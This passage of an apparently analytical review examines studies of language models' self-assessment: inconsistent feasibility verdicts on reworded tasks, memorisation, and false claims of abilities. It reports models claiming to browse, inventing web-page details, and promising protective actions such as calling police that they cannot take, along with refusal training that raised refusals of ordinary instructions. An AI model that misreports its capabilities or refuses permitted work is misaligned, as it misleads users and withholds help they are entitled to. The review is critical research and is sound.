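| Technology | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Engineering | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Medicine | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
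| All domains | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The "over 45% inconsistency" reported in the abstract is Claude's figure, the lowest of the four models. The average rejection rate across the models is about 65%.

The models' scores are hard to compare because each model judged altered versions of its own tasks. Claude may have the lowest score because its verdicts are steadier, or because its tasks were easier or more likely to stay feasible when altered. The experiment also includes no alterations meant to make a task infeasible, so a model that always answered FEASIBLE would get a perfect MIRAGE score of 0.

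Kale and Nadadur conclude that the effect is strongest in science and medicine, where they expect standard terminology and textbook problems to be most common. The scores support this for science but not for medicine, where the average score is level with technology's. Only GPT-4o and Claude score higher in both science and medicine than in any other domain, and GPT-4o's lead in medicine over technology is two verdicts out of 102. DeepSeek-V3's highest score is in technology, and Mistral Large's lowest score is in medicine.

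With so few tasks, differences of this size could easily be chance. Near the middle of the scale, a score based on 102 independent verdicts has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Here each task has three versions, and if a model tends to treat all three alike, the margin is closer to 17 points. The difference between Claude's 0.42 in medicine and 0.31 in technology could therefore be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why Claude and Mistral Large scored so much higher in science than in other domains. Kale and Nadadur recommend using the differences between domains to assign tasks to models, but most of those differences are too uncertain for that.

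Some evidence suggests that models treat the versions alike. In medicine, GPT-4o has a MIRAGE score of 0.84 and a SKEW score of 0.45. If the originals count as feasible, only one distribution of verdicts over the 34 tasks fits both scores, in which GPT-4o rejected all three versions of 27 tasks, accepted all three versions of four, and gave mixed verdicts on three. If it had rejected versions independently at the same overall rate, it would have rejected all three for only about 20 tasks. Its verdict therefore seems to have depended mostly on the task and hardly at all on the particular rewording. This pattern would be expected if the alterations tend to affect certain tasks every time, but also if GPT-4o would have rejected those 27 tasks in their original form.

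### Which of the two verdicts is wrong

When a model accepts a task but rejects an equally feasible altered version, Kale and Nadadur treat the first verdict as the mistake. They argue that the model overestimated itself when it accepted the original task, and they call this inflated self-knowledge.

The experiment can't show this because, as in *Line of Duty*, nobody checked which tasks the models could do. If GPT-4o could solve all four versions of its tasks, its rejections were false abstentions. About 59% of its verdicts would then be wrong, since it accepted every original and rejected 79% of the altered versions. If it could solve none of them, its approvals were wrong, and they made up about 41% of its verdicts. The error rate is high either way, but GPT-4o is too cautious in the first case and too confident in the second, so a developer would want to correct it in opposite directions.

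Kale and Nadadur warn that models with inflated self-knowledge tend to answer when they lack the knowledge, instead of abstaining. This goes further than their results support, since three of the four models declined more often than they answered in the final stage.

### Contradictions in the published tables

The SKEW scores also have problems. The last row is the plain average across the four domains. Kale and Nadadur do not report this average.

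| Domain | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Technology | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Engineering | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Medicine | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| All domains (published) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Average of the domains | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Since the domains are the same size, each overall score should equal the average of the domain scores. This holds for all four MIRAGE totals, but for only one SKEW total, DeepSeek-V3's. GPT-4o's SKEW total is off by 0.01 and Mistral Large's by 0.07. Claude's SKEW total of 0.32 is lower than its score in every domain, which is impossible for any weighted average.

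The SKEW scores also conflict with the MIRAGE scores in two places. The table of possible values shows that when the original counts as feasible, a task's SKEW must be between 0.5 and 1.5 times its MIRAGE. The same limits apply to averages over many tasks. The following calculations, which are not from the paper, apply these limits to the published figures.

Mistral Large's published SKEW for science is 0.34, which is lower than its MIRAGE of 0.96 allows. That MIRAGE means that the model rejected 98 of 102 altered tasks. SKEW must then be between 0.49 and 0.52, however the four accepted tasks are distributed among the 34 originals.

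Claude's published SKEW for technology is 0.48, just above the upper limit of 0.47. Claude rejected 32 altered tasks, and SKEW is highest if these belong to 32 different originals. Even a value of 0.47 would be a strange coincidence, because almost every original would need to have exactly one rejected version.

One possible explanation is that the science and technology columns were swapped by mistake in one of the two tables. Swapping them back would remove both conflicts and make all 16 pairs of scores possible. For example, Mistral Large's 0.96 would then belong with a SKEW of 0.51. This is a guess, and we can't tell from the scores which table contains the mistake. If it's the MIRAGE table, the domain with the most rejections is technology, not science.

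Kale and Nadadur may instead have calculated SKEW with fresh verdicts on the originals, obtained with the final prompt. Some originals would then count as infeasible, and a set in which the model rejects all four tasks has a SKEW of 0. To produce the published 0.34, Mistral Large would have had to reject between 10 and 15 of its 34 unaltered science tasks. In that case, Kale and Nadadur did run the missing control, and its result weakens the main finding, because rejecting the altered versions of those tasks was not a change of verdict.

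Neither explanation accounts for Claude's total, so there must be a separate error, such as a wrong figure or a total from a different run. Kale and Nadadur don't mention any of these discrepancies. The overall MIRAGE scores don't depend on the SKEW table, so the range from 46% to 79% still describes the models' answers. The SKEW scores are too unreliable to compare models.

### The published version

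The preprint appeared on 23 June 2025, and Kale and Nadadur described the work as accepted to a workshop in Copenhagen. The version in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's 2026 conference is dated 15 July 2026 and lists Kale as the only author.

The main addition is checks by domain experts. According to the published account, they spot-checked the original tasks for feasibility. They also examined the altered tasks and removed those that the translation had made harder or that had inconsistent data. These are the right checks because the alterations themselves could have made some tasks impossible.

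It isn't clear how much the checks changed. The published version has the same 408 altered tasks per model as the preprint and the same scores. If the experts had removed faulty tasks after the preprint, there should be fewer tasks or some new ones, and at least some scores should have changed. The experts may have checked the tasks before the preprint, which doesn't mention the checks, or they may have found nothing to remove. Kale's published account doesn't give the number of experts, the number of tasks they removed or how often they agreed. It also mentions manual spot checks on 10% of the samples, which were used to refine the alterations.

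The experts could judge whether a problem was well posed and solvable, but not whether the German version with new terms would be as easy for GPT-4o as the English original.

The paper links to a public GitHub repository for the code and results. The individual verdicts would settle most of the open questions about the tables, including whether the original tasks went through the final prompt. No one seems to have published a replication on newer models. Kale and Dhami later worked on training models to give steadier verdicts, but that work doesn't replace a replication because they tested two small models on unaltered tasks.

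## Whether memorisation explains the changed verdicts

Kale and Nadadur attribute the changed verdicts to memorisation. They think a model calls a task feasible because it remembers similar solved problems, so a small change to the task removes its confidence. This could plausibly explain part of the result, but their experiment can't distinguish it from at least four other explanations. Even if memorisation is the cause, the models weren't necessarily overconfident.

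### The argument for memorisation

Training data include many textbook problems in science and engineering, with their solutions. A model asked to write a task it can do will probably write one that resembles them. If memorisation is the explanation, the model then judges that it can do the task because the terms, numbers and format are familiar. The alterations change the terms, numbers and language but not the reasoning, so a model whose confidence came from being able to do the reasoning should be just as confident about the altered task. Kale and Nadadur compare a model that loses confidence to a medical student who has memorised old cases and feels sure of diagnosing new ones, but struggles when a case differs slightly.

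Research on models' internal workings supports part of this. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in Google's small Gemma 2 models that are active almost only on names the model knows facts about, and others that are active almost only on unfamiliar names. For example, "12 Angry Men" activates a "known" feature and "20 Angry Men" an "unknown" one. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller model declined nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Failing to recognise a name is therefore one cause of declining, and changing one number in the name can be enough to prevent recognition. However, these features respond to names, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that the mechanism may be specific to recalling facts. The effect was also weaker in the larger Gemma model.

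People make a similar mistake. In an experiment in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, participants who couldn't recall an item rated their feeling of knowing it. The average rating was 45.0 in a setting the experimenters had made familiar beforehand and 36.3 in a new one. But they then picked the right answer from six options about equally often in the two settings, 40% and 39% of the time.

### The logic puzzles behind the argument

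Kale and Nadadur take their test for memorisation from *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The principle is that someone who has memorised solutions does well on familiar problems and much worse on slight variants.

Xie and colleagues used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Oliver says "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave", and Jacob says "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight". The only solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Changing Oliver's last word to "knight" gives a logical variant in which both men are knights. A program checks every combination of knights and knaves, and the researchers kept only puzzles with exactly one solution. Each logical variant also had to have exactly one solution, different from the original's. Other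 variants kept the same logic but changed the names, the order of the statements or the labels "knight" and "knave".

Their memorisation score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not in the altered form:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio),

where the consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model also solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 when they are altered, the ratio is 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Accuracy is part of the formula because a model that solves nothing has nothing to lose when the puzzle changes.

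Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two people to eight. GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all its training puzzles. On the training puzzles with eight people, memorisation scores reached about 0.5. Changes to the logic made the models fail more often than changes to names or order. Among the puzzles they solved, the models also tended to be less consistent on training puzzles than on new ones, especially when the puzzles were harder. This comparison is the best evidence of memorisation, because a model may also fail on variants of puzzles it has never seen.

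The same training also improved the models' reasoning. Training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on new puzzles of other sizes. GPT-4o mini scored close to zero on eight-person puzzles before training and 52% on new ones after training on 10,000 puzzles with answers but no worked steps. Llama improved somewhat even when every training answer was wrong for at least one person, but GPT-4o mini did not. Llama apparently learned from the parts of the answers that were right.

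As training continued, the memorisation score rose even though the models became more consistent on the puzzles they solved. The score is accuracy multiplied by the share of solved puzzles on which the model is inconsistent, and accuracy also rose. For example, if accuracy goes from 0.4 to 0.9 and the inconsistent share falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the score rises from 0.32 to 0.45. A model that has seen many similar problems may therefore have memorised some of them and also become better at solving new ones, in which case familiarity is a reasonable basis for confidence.

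Kale and Nadadur's experiment lacks most of what made this inference possible. They don't know which problems the models saw in training, so they can't compare familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones. They also measure verdicts instead of correct answers, and memorisation should affect the two differently. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as the liars, the trained models got almost every puzzle wrong, apparently because they ignored the change. A model that ignores changes to a task it has called feasible will still call it feasible. If models rely on memorisation, their verdicts should therefore change only when the alteration is large enough that they no longer recognise the task.

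### Selecting tasks at the limit

Some verdicts would change even without memorisation, because Kale and Nadadur asked for borderline tasks and kept only those the model then approved.

Suppose that for each task, the model would judge a share p of all equivalent wordings feasible, and that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each task passes two independent checks, one when the model writes it as feasible and one when it validates it. A task passes both with probability p², so tasks with a high p are more common among those that remain. Their average p is

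∫ p · p² dp / ∫ p² dp = (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The next verdict is therefore "infeasible" 25% of the time. This is more than half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rejection rate of 46%, but less than a third of GPT-4o's 79%.

The 25% depends on the assumption about p. Since the prompt was for borderline tasks, the values of p may be close together. If p were 0.6 for every task, the model would reject 40% of later wordings, nearly as many as Claude did.

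Selection alone isn't a credible explanation for GPT-4o's 79%, whatever we assume about p. The tasks that pass a check have an average p at least as high as that of all the tasks checked, so selection can't raise the rejection rate from one check to the next. For selection alone to produce the 79%, GPT-4o would have had to reject at least 79% of its own tasks at validation. Kale and Nadadur don't report how many tasks failed validation, but in *Line of Duty* GPT-4o declined only about 13% to 21% of the unaltered tasks it had written as feasible.

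The pattern of GPT-4o's verdicts doesn't fit either. If p were spread evenly, a model would reject all three altered versions of only 5% of tasks, or about two of the 34 in each domain. The published scores imply that GPT-4o did so for 27 of the 34 medical tasks.

### A different prompt for the final verdict

The models gave their first and final verdicts in response to different prompts, and Kale and Nadadur report no verdicts on unaltered tasks under the final prompt. Research on other kinds of judgement suggests that the difference in prompts could matter a great deal.

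In their study of verdicts on everyday quarrels, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions while leaving the stories unchanged. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets out how the model should behave, changed 22.5%. For GPT-4.1, this move changed 39% of verdicts, although its verdicts varied on only 3.9% of stories when nothing changed. The models chose from five verdicts, which left more room for change than a choice between feasible and infeasible.

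Stated confidence is similarly sensitive to wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence was less stable when the researchers reworded the request for confidence (0.913, where higher is more stable) than when they reworded the prompt for the answer (0.986).

The change of prompt could therefore account for a large part of the rejections, but its actual contribution is unknown.

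### Damaged tasks

As the gene example showed, changing the numbers can make a task contradictory. This can happen even when some numbers rise and others fall. Suppose a problem has two possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which must add up to 1. If the program raises the first by 15% and lowers the second by 15%, they become 0.69 and 0.34, which add up to 1.03. Reversing the directions gives 0.51 and 0.46, which add up to 0.97.

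Kale and Nadadur would point to their safeguards, especially the expert checks described in the published version. If those checks worked even moderately well, damage to the tasks can't explain most of the rejections. For GPT-4o, the experts would have had to miss faults in well over half of the tasks.

A smaller share of the tasks could easily be faulty. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed one number in each of a set of school mathematics problems, intending to change the answer, but in about 10% of cases the answer stayed the same. Their edits failed in a different way from Kale and Nadadur's, but they show that even simple edits to easy problems can fail this often. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by using a program to check each logical variant.

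### Weaker performance in other languages

If a model is worse at solving problems in German, Spanish or French than in English, it may be correct when it rates a problem as feasible for itself in English but infeasible in translation.

Liu and colleagues gave models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages. They cut off each model's written reasoning at various points, asked for an answer, and averaged the accuracy over all the points. These are the results for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

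| Problems | English | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School level | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Competition level | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

On the harder problems, the model scored at most half as well in the other three languages as in English. Kale and Nadadur's tasks were also meant to be hard, and their models had to give a verdict before writing out any reasoning. Changing the language could therefore have reduced the models' real ability.

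The gap is probably smaller for the models that Kale and Nadadur tested. Liu and colleagues made the model reason in the language of the problem, whereas GPT-4o had an English prompt and English data and was free to work in English. The gap also varies between models. Nemotron-32B, a stronger reasoning model, averaged 0.43 on the competition problems in English and 0.38 to 0.41 in the other three languages.

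### Memorisation without overconfidence

If the altered tasks are feasible, the model is wrong to call them "infeasible". This error is as consistent with underconfidence as with inflated confidence. Whether either verdict misjudges the model's own ability depends on which versions of the tasks the model can solve.

| Original task | Altered task | "Feasible" for the original | "Infeasible" for the altered task |
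|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves it | Model fails | Right | Right |
| Model solves it | Model solves it | Right | Too cautious |
| Model fails | Model fails | Overconfident | Right |
| Model fails | Model solves it | Overconfident | Too cautious |

The first row describes a model that has memorised a solution and can't adapt it. Both of its verdicts are correct, because it can do the original task, though only from memory, and it recognises that it can't do the altered one. The medical student in Kale and Nadadur's comparison is overconfident because he or she remains confident about the altered cases, whereas the models in their experiment mostly lost confidence when the task changed.

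The prompts asked whether a task was feasible, and a model can truthfully say yes to a task it can do from memory. Kale and Nadadur could argue that such a model still overestimates its reasoning, but to show this they would need altered tasks that it called feasible and then failed.

### Controls in related experiments

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study used better controls. They measured the noise on unedited stories first, held the instructions constant when they edited the stories, and tested changes to the instructions separately. Two reviewers also checked 100 edited stories. Both judged the central conflict intact in every one, and 94% of the stories passed all five checks.

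They then tested whether an edit is more likely to change a model's verdict when its verdicts on the original story already vary between runs. For each of 200 stories, they collected 15 verdicts from each model, used 14 to measure the variation, and compared the verdict after the edit with the remaining one. Using the same run for both would have created a false correlation, because an unusual verdict in that run would have raised both figures. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, although the abstract gives a higher range of 0.37 to 0.71. An edit was roughly twice as likely to change the verdict on a story where the model's verdicts varied a lot as on one where they hardly varied.

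If the same is true of feasibility verdicts, asking for borderline tasks will produce many changed verdicts, regardless of the edit or what the model has memorised.

Their way of measuring noise understates the effect of the edits, a weakness that a feasibility study should avoid. They count a story as inconsistent if its three runs are not unanimous, but they ran each edited story only once. A single new run disagrees with the majority less often than three runs disagree among themselves. The trivial edits, which changed 7.5% of verdicts, may therefore have had a small real effect. For GPT-4.1 they changed 7.3%, nearly twice its noise figure of 3.9%.

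As another control, Liu and colleagues edited school problems that a model had answered correctly without writing any reasoning, either changing a number or paraphrasing the text. A model that merely recalls answers should repeat the old answer when the number changes, and may fail when the wording changes. After a number changed, the 32-billion-parameter model gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts on 32% of the English problems, or 20% when it could write out its reasoning. After a paraphrase, it gave the right answer in at least one of ten attempts on 81% of problems without reasoning and 99% with it. The model had probably memorised some answers, but it worked out most of them.

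People also respond to changes in wording. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave the same reworded instructions to crowd workers and to five open-weight models. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion in it. A different group of people saw each version. For each version, the researchers measured how far the distribution of answers was from the distribution under the original instructions, where 0 means the two are identical.

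The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher human average may reflect sample size rather than less stable judgements, because there were only ten human answers for each text and version, compared with 100 from each model, and small samples differ more by chance. The spread of the distances is more informative. Their standard deviation was 0.14 for models but only 0.03 for people, so it hardly mattered which rewording people saw. Reversing the order of the answer options gave a distance of 0.48 for one model, while swapping a conjunction gave distances of 0.10 or less for all five.

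The rewordings had some effect on people. Eight of the 18 comparisons were statistically significant, although three of those eight involved a different set of answer options. The tests also treated the answers as independent, even though each person rated 20 texts, so the true number may be lower. People saw the same texts in every condition, and memorised solutions are unlikely to explain why their answers shifted. Sensitivity to wording is therefore weak evidence of memorisation in a model, unless the model is more sensitive on material it has seen before.

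### An experiment that would decide

Xie and colleagues' puzzles would make a good test, because the experimenter can control which ones the model has seen. The experimenter would generate several thousand puzzles and train a model on a random half of them, with their solutions. The seen and unseen puzzles would then be equally difficult on average.

The experimenter would ask the model whether it can solve each puzzle, ten times for the original and ten times for each altered version, using the same prompt each time. Each version would contain one kind of alteration, and a program would confirm that it still has exactly one solution. The experimenter would keep every puzzle, including those the model first called infeasible. Some puzzles should have no solution, such as one where Oliver says that Jacob is a knight and Jacob says that Oliver is a knave. These would show whether the model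 calls everything feasible. The experimenter would also repeat part of the test with Kale and Nadadur's two prompts.

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Memorisation | Alterations reduce "feasible" verdicts much more for trained puzzles than for unseen ones |
| Selection | Rejections rise on a second check only if the experimenter drops the puzzles rejected at first, and they rise for unaltered puzzles too |
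| Different prompts | The final prompt leads to more rejections even when the puzzle is unaltered |
| Damaged tasks | Rejections largely disappear once a program has checked every version |
| Language | Rejections rise mainly for translated puzzles, and the model also solves fewer of them |

Suppose that altering puzzles from the model's training data lowers the share of "feasible" verdicts from 90% to 50%, and that making the same alterations to unseen puzzles lowers it from 60% to 55%. The first drop is 35 points larger than the second, and that difference is the effect of having seen the puzzle. If both drops were the same size, memorising particular puzzles would not explain the change.

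To find out whether the confidence is inflated, the experimenter would let the model attempt every version several times and compare its verdicts with its success rate. A model that labels 90% of the trained puzzles "feasible" and solves 90% of them is not overconfident, even if it solves them from memory.

Training on puzzles may not produce the same kind of familiarity as ordinary training on textbooks and web pages, so a second test could use OLMo, a family of models with public training data. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, traced these models' stated confidence in factual answers to training texts. For each answer, they retrieved texts similar to the question and answer, and others similar to the request for a confidence rating, then estimated which had more influence on the stated confidence.

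Texts about the subject had more influence in about 59% of comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but only 44% for the 13-billion-parameter version. The larger model's confidence seems to depend more on how people express confidence in general than on related material in its training data, which does not fit the memorisation argument. Xia and colleagues caution that individual influence estimates are noisy, so they rely on totals over many questions. Applying their method to feasibility verdicts could show whether models most often change their first verdict on tasks where it depended most on similar problems in the training data.

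## Rewording direct questions about a model's abilities

Memorised solutions, faulty edits and weaker German all complicate a model's verdict on a hard problem, but they matter much less when the question is about a tool. An assistant's internet access depends on whether its product includes a browser or search tool, which a tester can check. In any one product, "Can you browse the internet?" and "Could you look this up for me now?" therefore have the same right answer. If a model with neither tool answers "no" to the first and "Sure, here's what I found" to the second, its verdict has flipped, and we know the second one is wrong.

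The second question is also a request, so a model can answer it by acting, and what it does can differ from what it says. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that asking models to say whether they needed a tool changed whether they called one in up to nearly half of samples.

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied real chats from 2023 and 2024 with a service that ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without tools, in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. In 221 conversations about Python, users wrote as if the assistant could read web pages. The assistant explicitly denied having some ability in only about 25% of them, mostly after a direct request to read or summarise a page. When users wanted a program to extract data from a page, it typically invented details of the page's structure. These were different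 requests from different users, so the wording may not explain the difference. The 25% is probably too low, because it comes from a search for phrases such as "I cannot".

### The same question in different products

The right answer to an ability question depends on the product and settings in which the model runs. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python in 2023, at first only for paying subscribers who switched it on. Two people using GPT-4 on the same day could ask "Can you run this code?" and get opposite answers, both correct.

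Whether a model can do a task may depend on its tools, so a changed answer is a fault only if the tools are unchanged. A tester who compares answers from a company's app and its developer interface may be comparing models with different tools. A "no" that was right last year may also be wrong today if the company has since added search.

### Tasks that a text-only model cannot do

*Recognizing Limits* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2025) tested whether models recognise tasks that are infeasible for a language model without tools. It sorted these tasks into four categories. The last two columns show how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separated each category from feasible tasks, measured by AUROC.

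| Category | Example | Tasks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Change a car tyre | 430 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Virtual interaction | Find a nearby shop that sells hammers | 531 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Non-text input or output | Translate the speech in a video | 464 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Self-awareness | Describe something that challenged your worldview | 473 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

GPT-4 wrote the tasks from a definition and a few examples of each category, and wrote 1,850 feasible tasks for comparison. The researchers removed near-duplicates, and two people reviewed each remaining task. The feasible tasks tended to be longer, so the researchers matched the two groups by length to prevent a model from using length as a clue.

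They then asked each model for the probability that it could do the task. They explained in the prompt that a language model isn't a person, can handle only text and has no access to outside resources. This nearly tells the model the answer, since it only has to check each task against those limits.

With this prompt, GPT-4's AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.967 whether it gave the probability immediately or first named the type of task, attempted an answer, or did both. LLaMA-2 70B's AUROC varied more, from 0.841 to 0.927.

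GPT-4 did worse on tasks from other sources. Its AUROC fell to 0.847 on 400 tasks written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4 recognises its own infeasible tasks more easily, but the Claude tasks may also have been less clear-cut. An earlier version of the paper, *Defining Boundaries* (2024), reports a much smaller drop, to 0.941, on tasks written by GPT-3.5. Long instructions that mixed possible and impossible steps were also harder, with an AUROC of 0.865.

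In a separate test, the researchers gave models the infeasible tasks with no definitions and no question about feasibility, and counted refusals by searching for words of apology or inability. GPT-4o refused 19.0% of the tasks in their own benchmark and 58.5% of 200 infeasible tasks from another dataset. GPT-3.5 refused 35.9% and 58.0%. (The paper's text says that GPT-4o, "the best-performing model", rejects 58.1% across benchmarks, which doesn't match its table.)

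The AUROC near 0.97 and the refusal rate of 19% measure different things in different models, so they aren't directly comparable. The refusal rate also counts some reasonable replies as failures, such as explaining how to change a tyre when asked to change one, or writing a short piece of fiction when asked about a worldview. Because the definitions and the question about feasibility were removed together, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

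The labels apply only to models without tools. Many current products include search, which makes the request to find a nearby hammer shop feasible.

### The cost of training models to decline

Zhang and colleagues also trained small models to decline infeasible tasks. They had GPT-4 rate each example in a standard training set five times, and replaced the answer with a refusal if the average probability of success was below 0.5. This changed about 7.5% of the examples.

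| LLaMA-2 7B | Ordinary training | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses infeasible tasks, own benchmark | 18.7% | 32.1% |
| Refuses infeasible tasks, other dataset | 13.0% | 73.5% |
| Refuses ordinary instructions | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| Win rate against LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 55.1% | 44.3% |

The win rate measures helpfulness by having GPT-4o choose the better of two replies to ordinary instructions. It fell by about 11 points, but refusals of those instructions rose by only one point, so the added refusals can explain only a small part of the drop. On a second set of ordinary instructions, refusals rose from 8.5% to 12.9%.

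The choice of which examples get refusals matters. Assigning the same number of refusals to randomly chosen examples reduced the win rate to 29.6%, and the model refused 18.4% of ordinary instructions.

Some of the false abstentions suggest that the trained models reacted to particular words. One model declined to answer "Is it possible to reproduce a song on a synthesizer?", which mentions a device but can be answered in text. A model that reacts to such words will probably change its judgement when a paraphrase adds or removes them.

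### Paraphrases, false roles and false premises

A small informal test from December 2025 reworded direct questions about a model's abilities. Some prompts were plain paraphrases, such as asking whether a model can browse the internet and then whether it can look things up online. Others gave the model a false role, such as a system with administrator access, or a false premise, such as "Since you can browse the web…". Some prompts were single questions, and others were short conversations that put increasing pressure on the model.

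A larger language model scored the answers from 0 to 4, with points lost for claiming abilities the model lacked and for contradicting earlier answers. Divided by 4, the average scores were:

| Model | Parameters | Paraphrases | False roles | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

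The rubric combines accuracy with consistency, so these scores are not flip rates, and a score of 0.76 doesn't mean that 76% of the answers agreed. False roles and premises lowered Qwen's and Phi-3's scores but not TinyLlama's.

The test is weak evidence even about these models. One person designed and ran it, and checked only a sample of the scores by hand after an earlier automatic method had made many mistakes. The test had no baseline from repeating the same question. The models had no tools in any condition, so a model that denied every ability would have scored very well. One model that was asked to imagine it could browse got full marks under the rubric for replying that it couldn't access live data "even hypothetically". All three models are also far smaller than the ones most people use.

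*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 larger models but did not reword the questions. In its knowledge-boundary task, a model answers 453 expert-level questions, then says in a separate conversation whether it knows how to solve each one. The score is the share of questions where this judgement matches whether it answered correctly, averaged over five runs. This measures the accuracy of the model's judgements, and averaging hides any changes between runs.

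Another *AwarenessBench* task covers the limits of being an AI, including whether the model can change how it responds in future because of the current conversation. The models averaged about 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. Here too the correct answer can depend on the deployment, since "yes" might be correct for a product with memory across conversations.

### How context changes claims of ability

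A model's description of itself can change with the surrounding conversation even when the wording of the question stays the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 90% of questions about its own identity when they came at the start, but only 63.3% after a conversation about chakras. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

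Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, studied models that claim to take protective actions they can't take, such as calling the police. The system prompt made the model an assistant at a water park, bar, restaurant, park or library, but gave it no tools and didn't mention its limits. The model then read about an injury or dispute, either as one person's account or as an argument between the people involved. The study ran each of eight models 100 times in each of 17 conditions, for 13,600 sessions.

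Lee counted "I'll call the police" as a false claim, but did not count advice to tell staff, who would call the police. Lee also counted offers such as "do you want me to call the staff?", because the model had no way to call them. Two people checked every label and agreed on 98% before resolving the rest.

The table gives the average percentage of sessions with a false claim. The first two columns cover six incidents in the service settings, and the last covers two arguments between partners that had turned violent.

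| Model | One person's account | Argument | Argument between partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 97 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18 | 100 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 44 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 18 | 77 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 93 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 48 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48 | 98 | 29 |
| Mistral Large | 4 | 81 | 6 |

None of the models could contact anyone in any condition, so every claim otherwise was false. With 100 sessions per condition, random variation can't explain a rise from 10% to 97%. Results also differed widely between settings, which the averages don't show. When people argued in front of it, GPT-5.6 made false claims in every restaurant session but in no park session.

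Lee attributes the low rates for violence between partners to safety training, which teaches models to refer people to crisis services. On this view, models make up an action when they have a role to play but no learned response. Lee presents this as an interpretation, and the experiment didn't test it. The abstract overstates the result by describing the rates as at "floor levels" in all eight models, when Gemini and Gemma each reached 40% in one of the two arguments.

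The design can't separate the effects of context and wording, because each condition used a single wording and the arguments also came with instructions about the format of the reply. Some claims may have been role-play. On a simulated flight, Grok described treating a passenger's burn in every session when a crew member asked for help, and in none when the passenger wrote alone.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares the effects of context and paraphrasing on models' preferences and values, but not on claims about their abilities. Changing the deployment context produced a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons, and paraphrasing in 10%. If ability claims behave similarly, a test that only paraphrases "Can you browse?" will miss most of the instability.

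### Telling a model what it can do

Lee recommends telling models their limits but didn't test this. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Empty Commitments*, and also changed the tools while keeping the requests the same. They used 293 requests to do something later, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." The model had either no tools, a few basic ones such as a clock and a calculator, or the basic ones plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to staff.

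A reply failed if it promised something the model couldn't do, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something possible without calling the necessary tool. With no tools and no information about their limits, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. Adding a few sentences of facts, such as that the model runs only when the user sends a message, reduced these rates to 25.0% and 1.7%. The requests were identical, so the information alone caused the improvement. *Recognizing Limits* does not include this comparison.

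The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-6.1 Sol scored all the replies, including its own, and often gave failing marks to replies that human reviewers accepted. After allowing for this, Tang and colleagues put the open models' failure rate at 31.5% or more.

Their results also complicate Lee's account that a service role encourages false claims. With only basic tools, the open models failed less often as a utility company's support agent (18.3%) than as a general assistant (32.8%).

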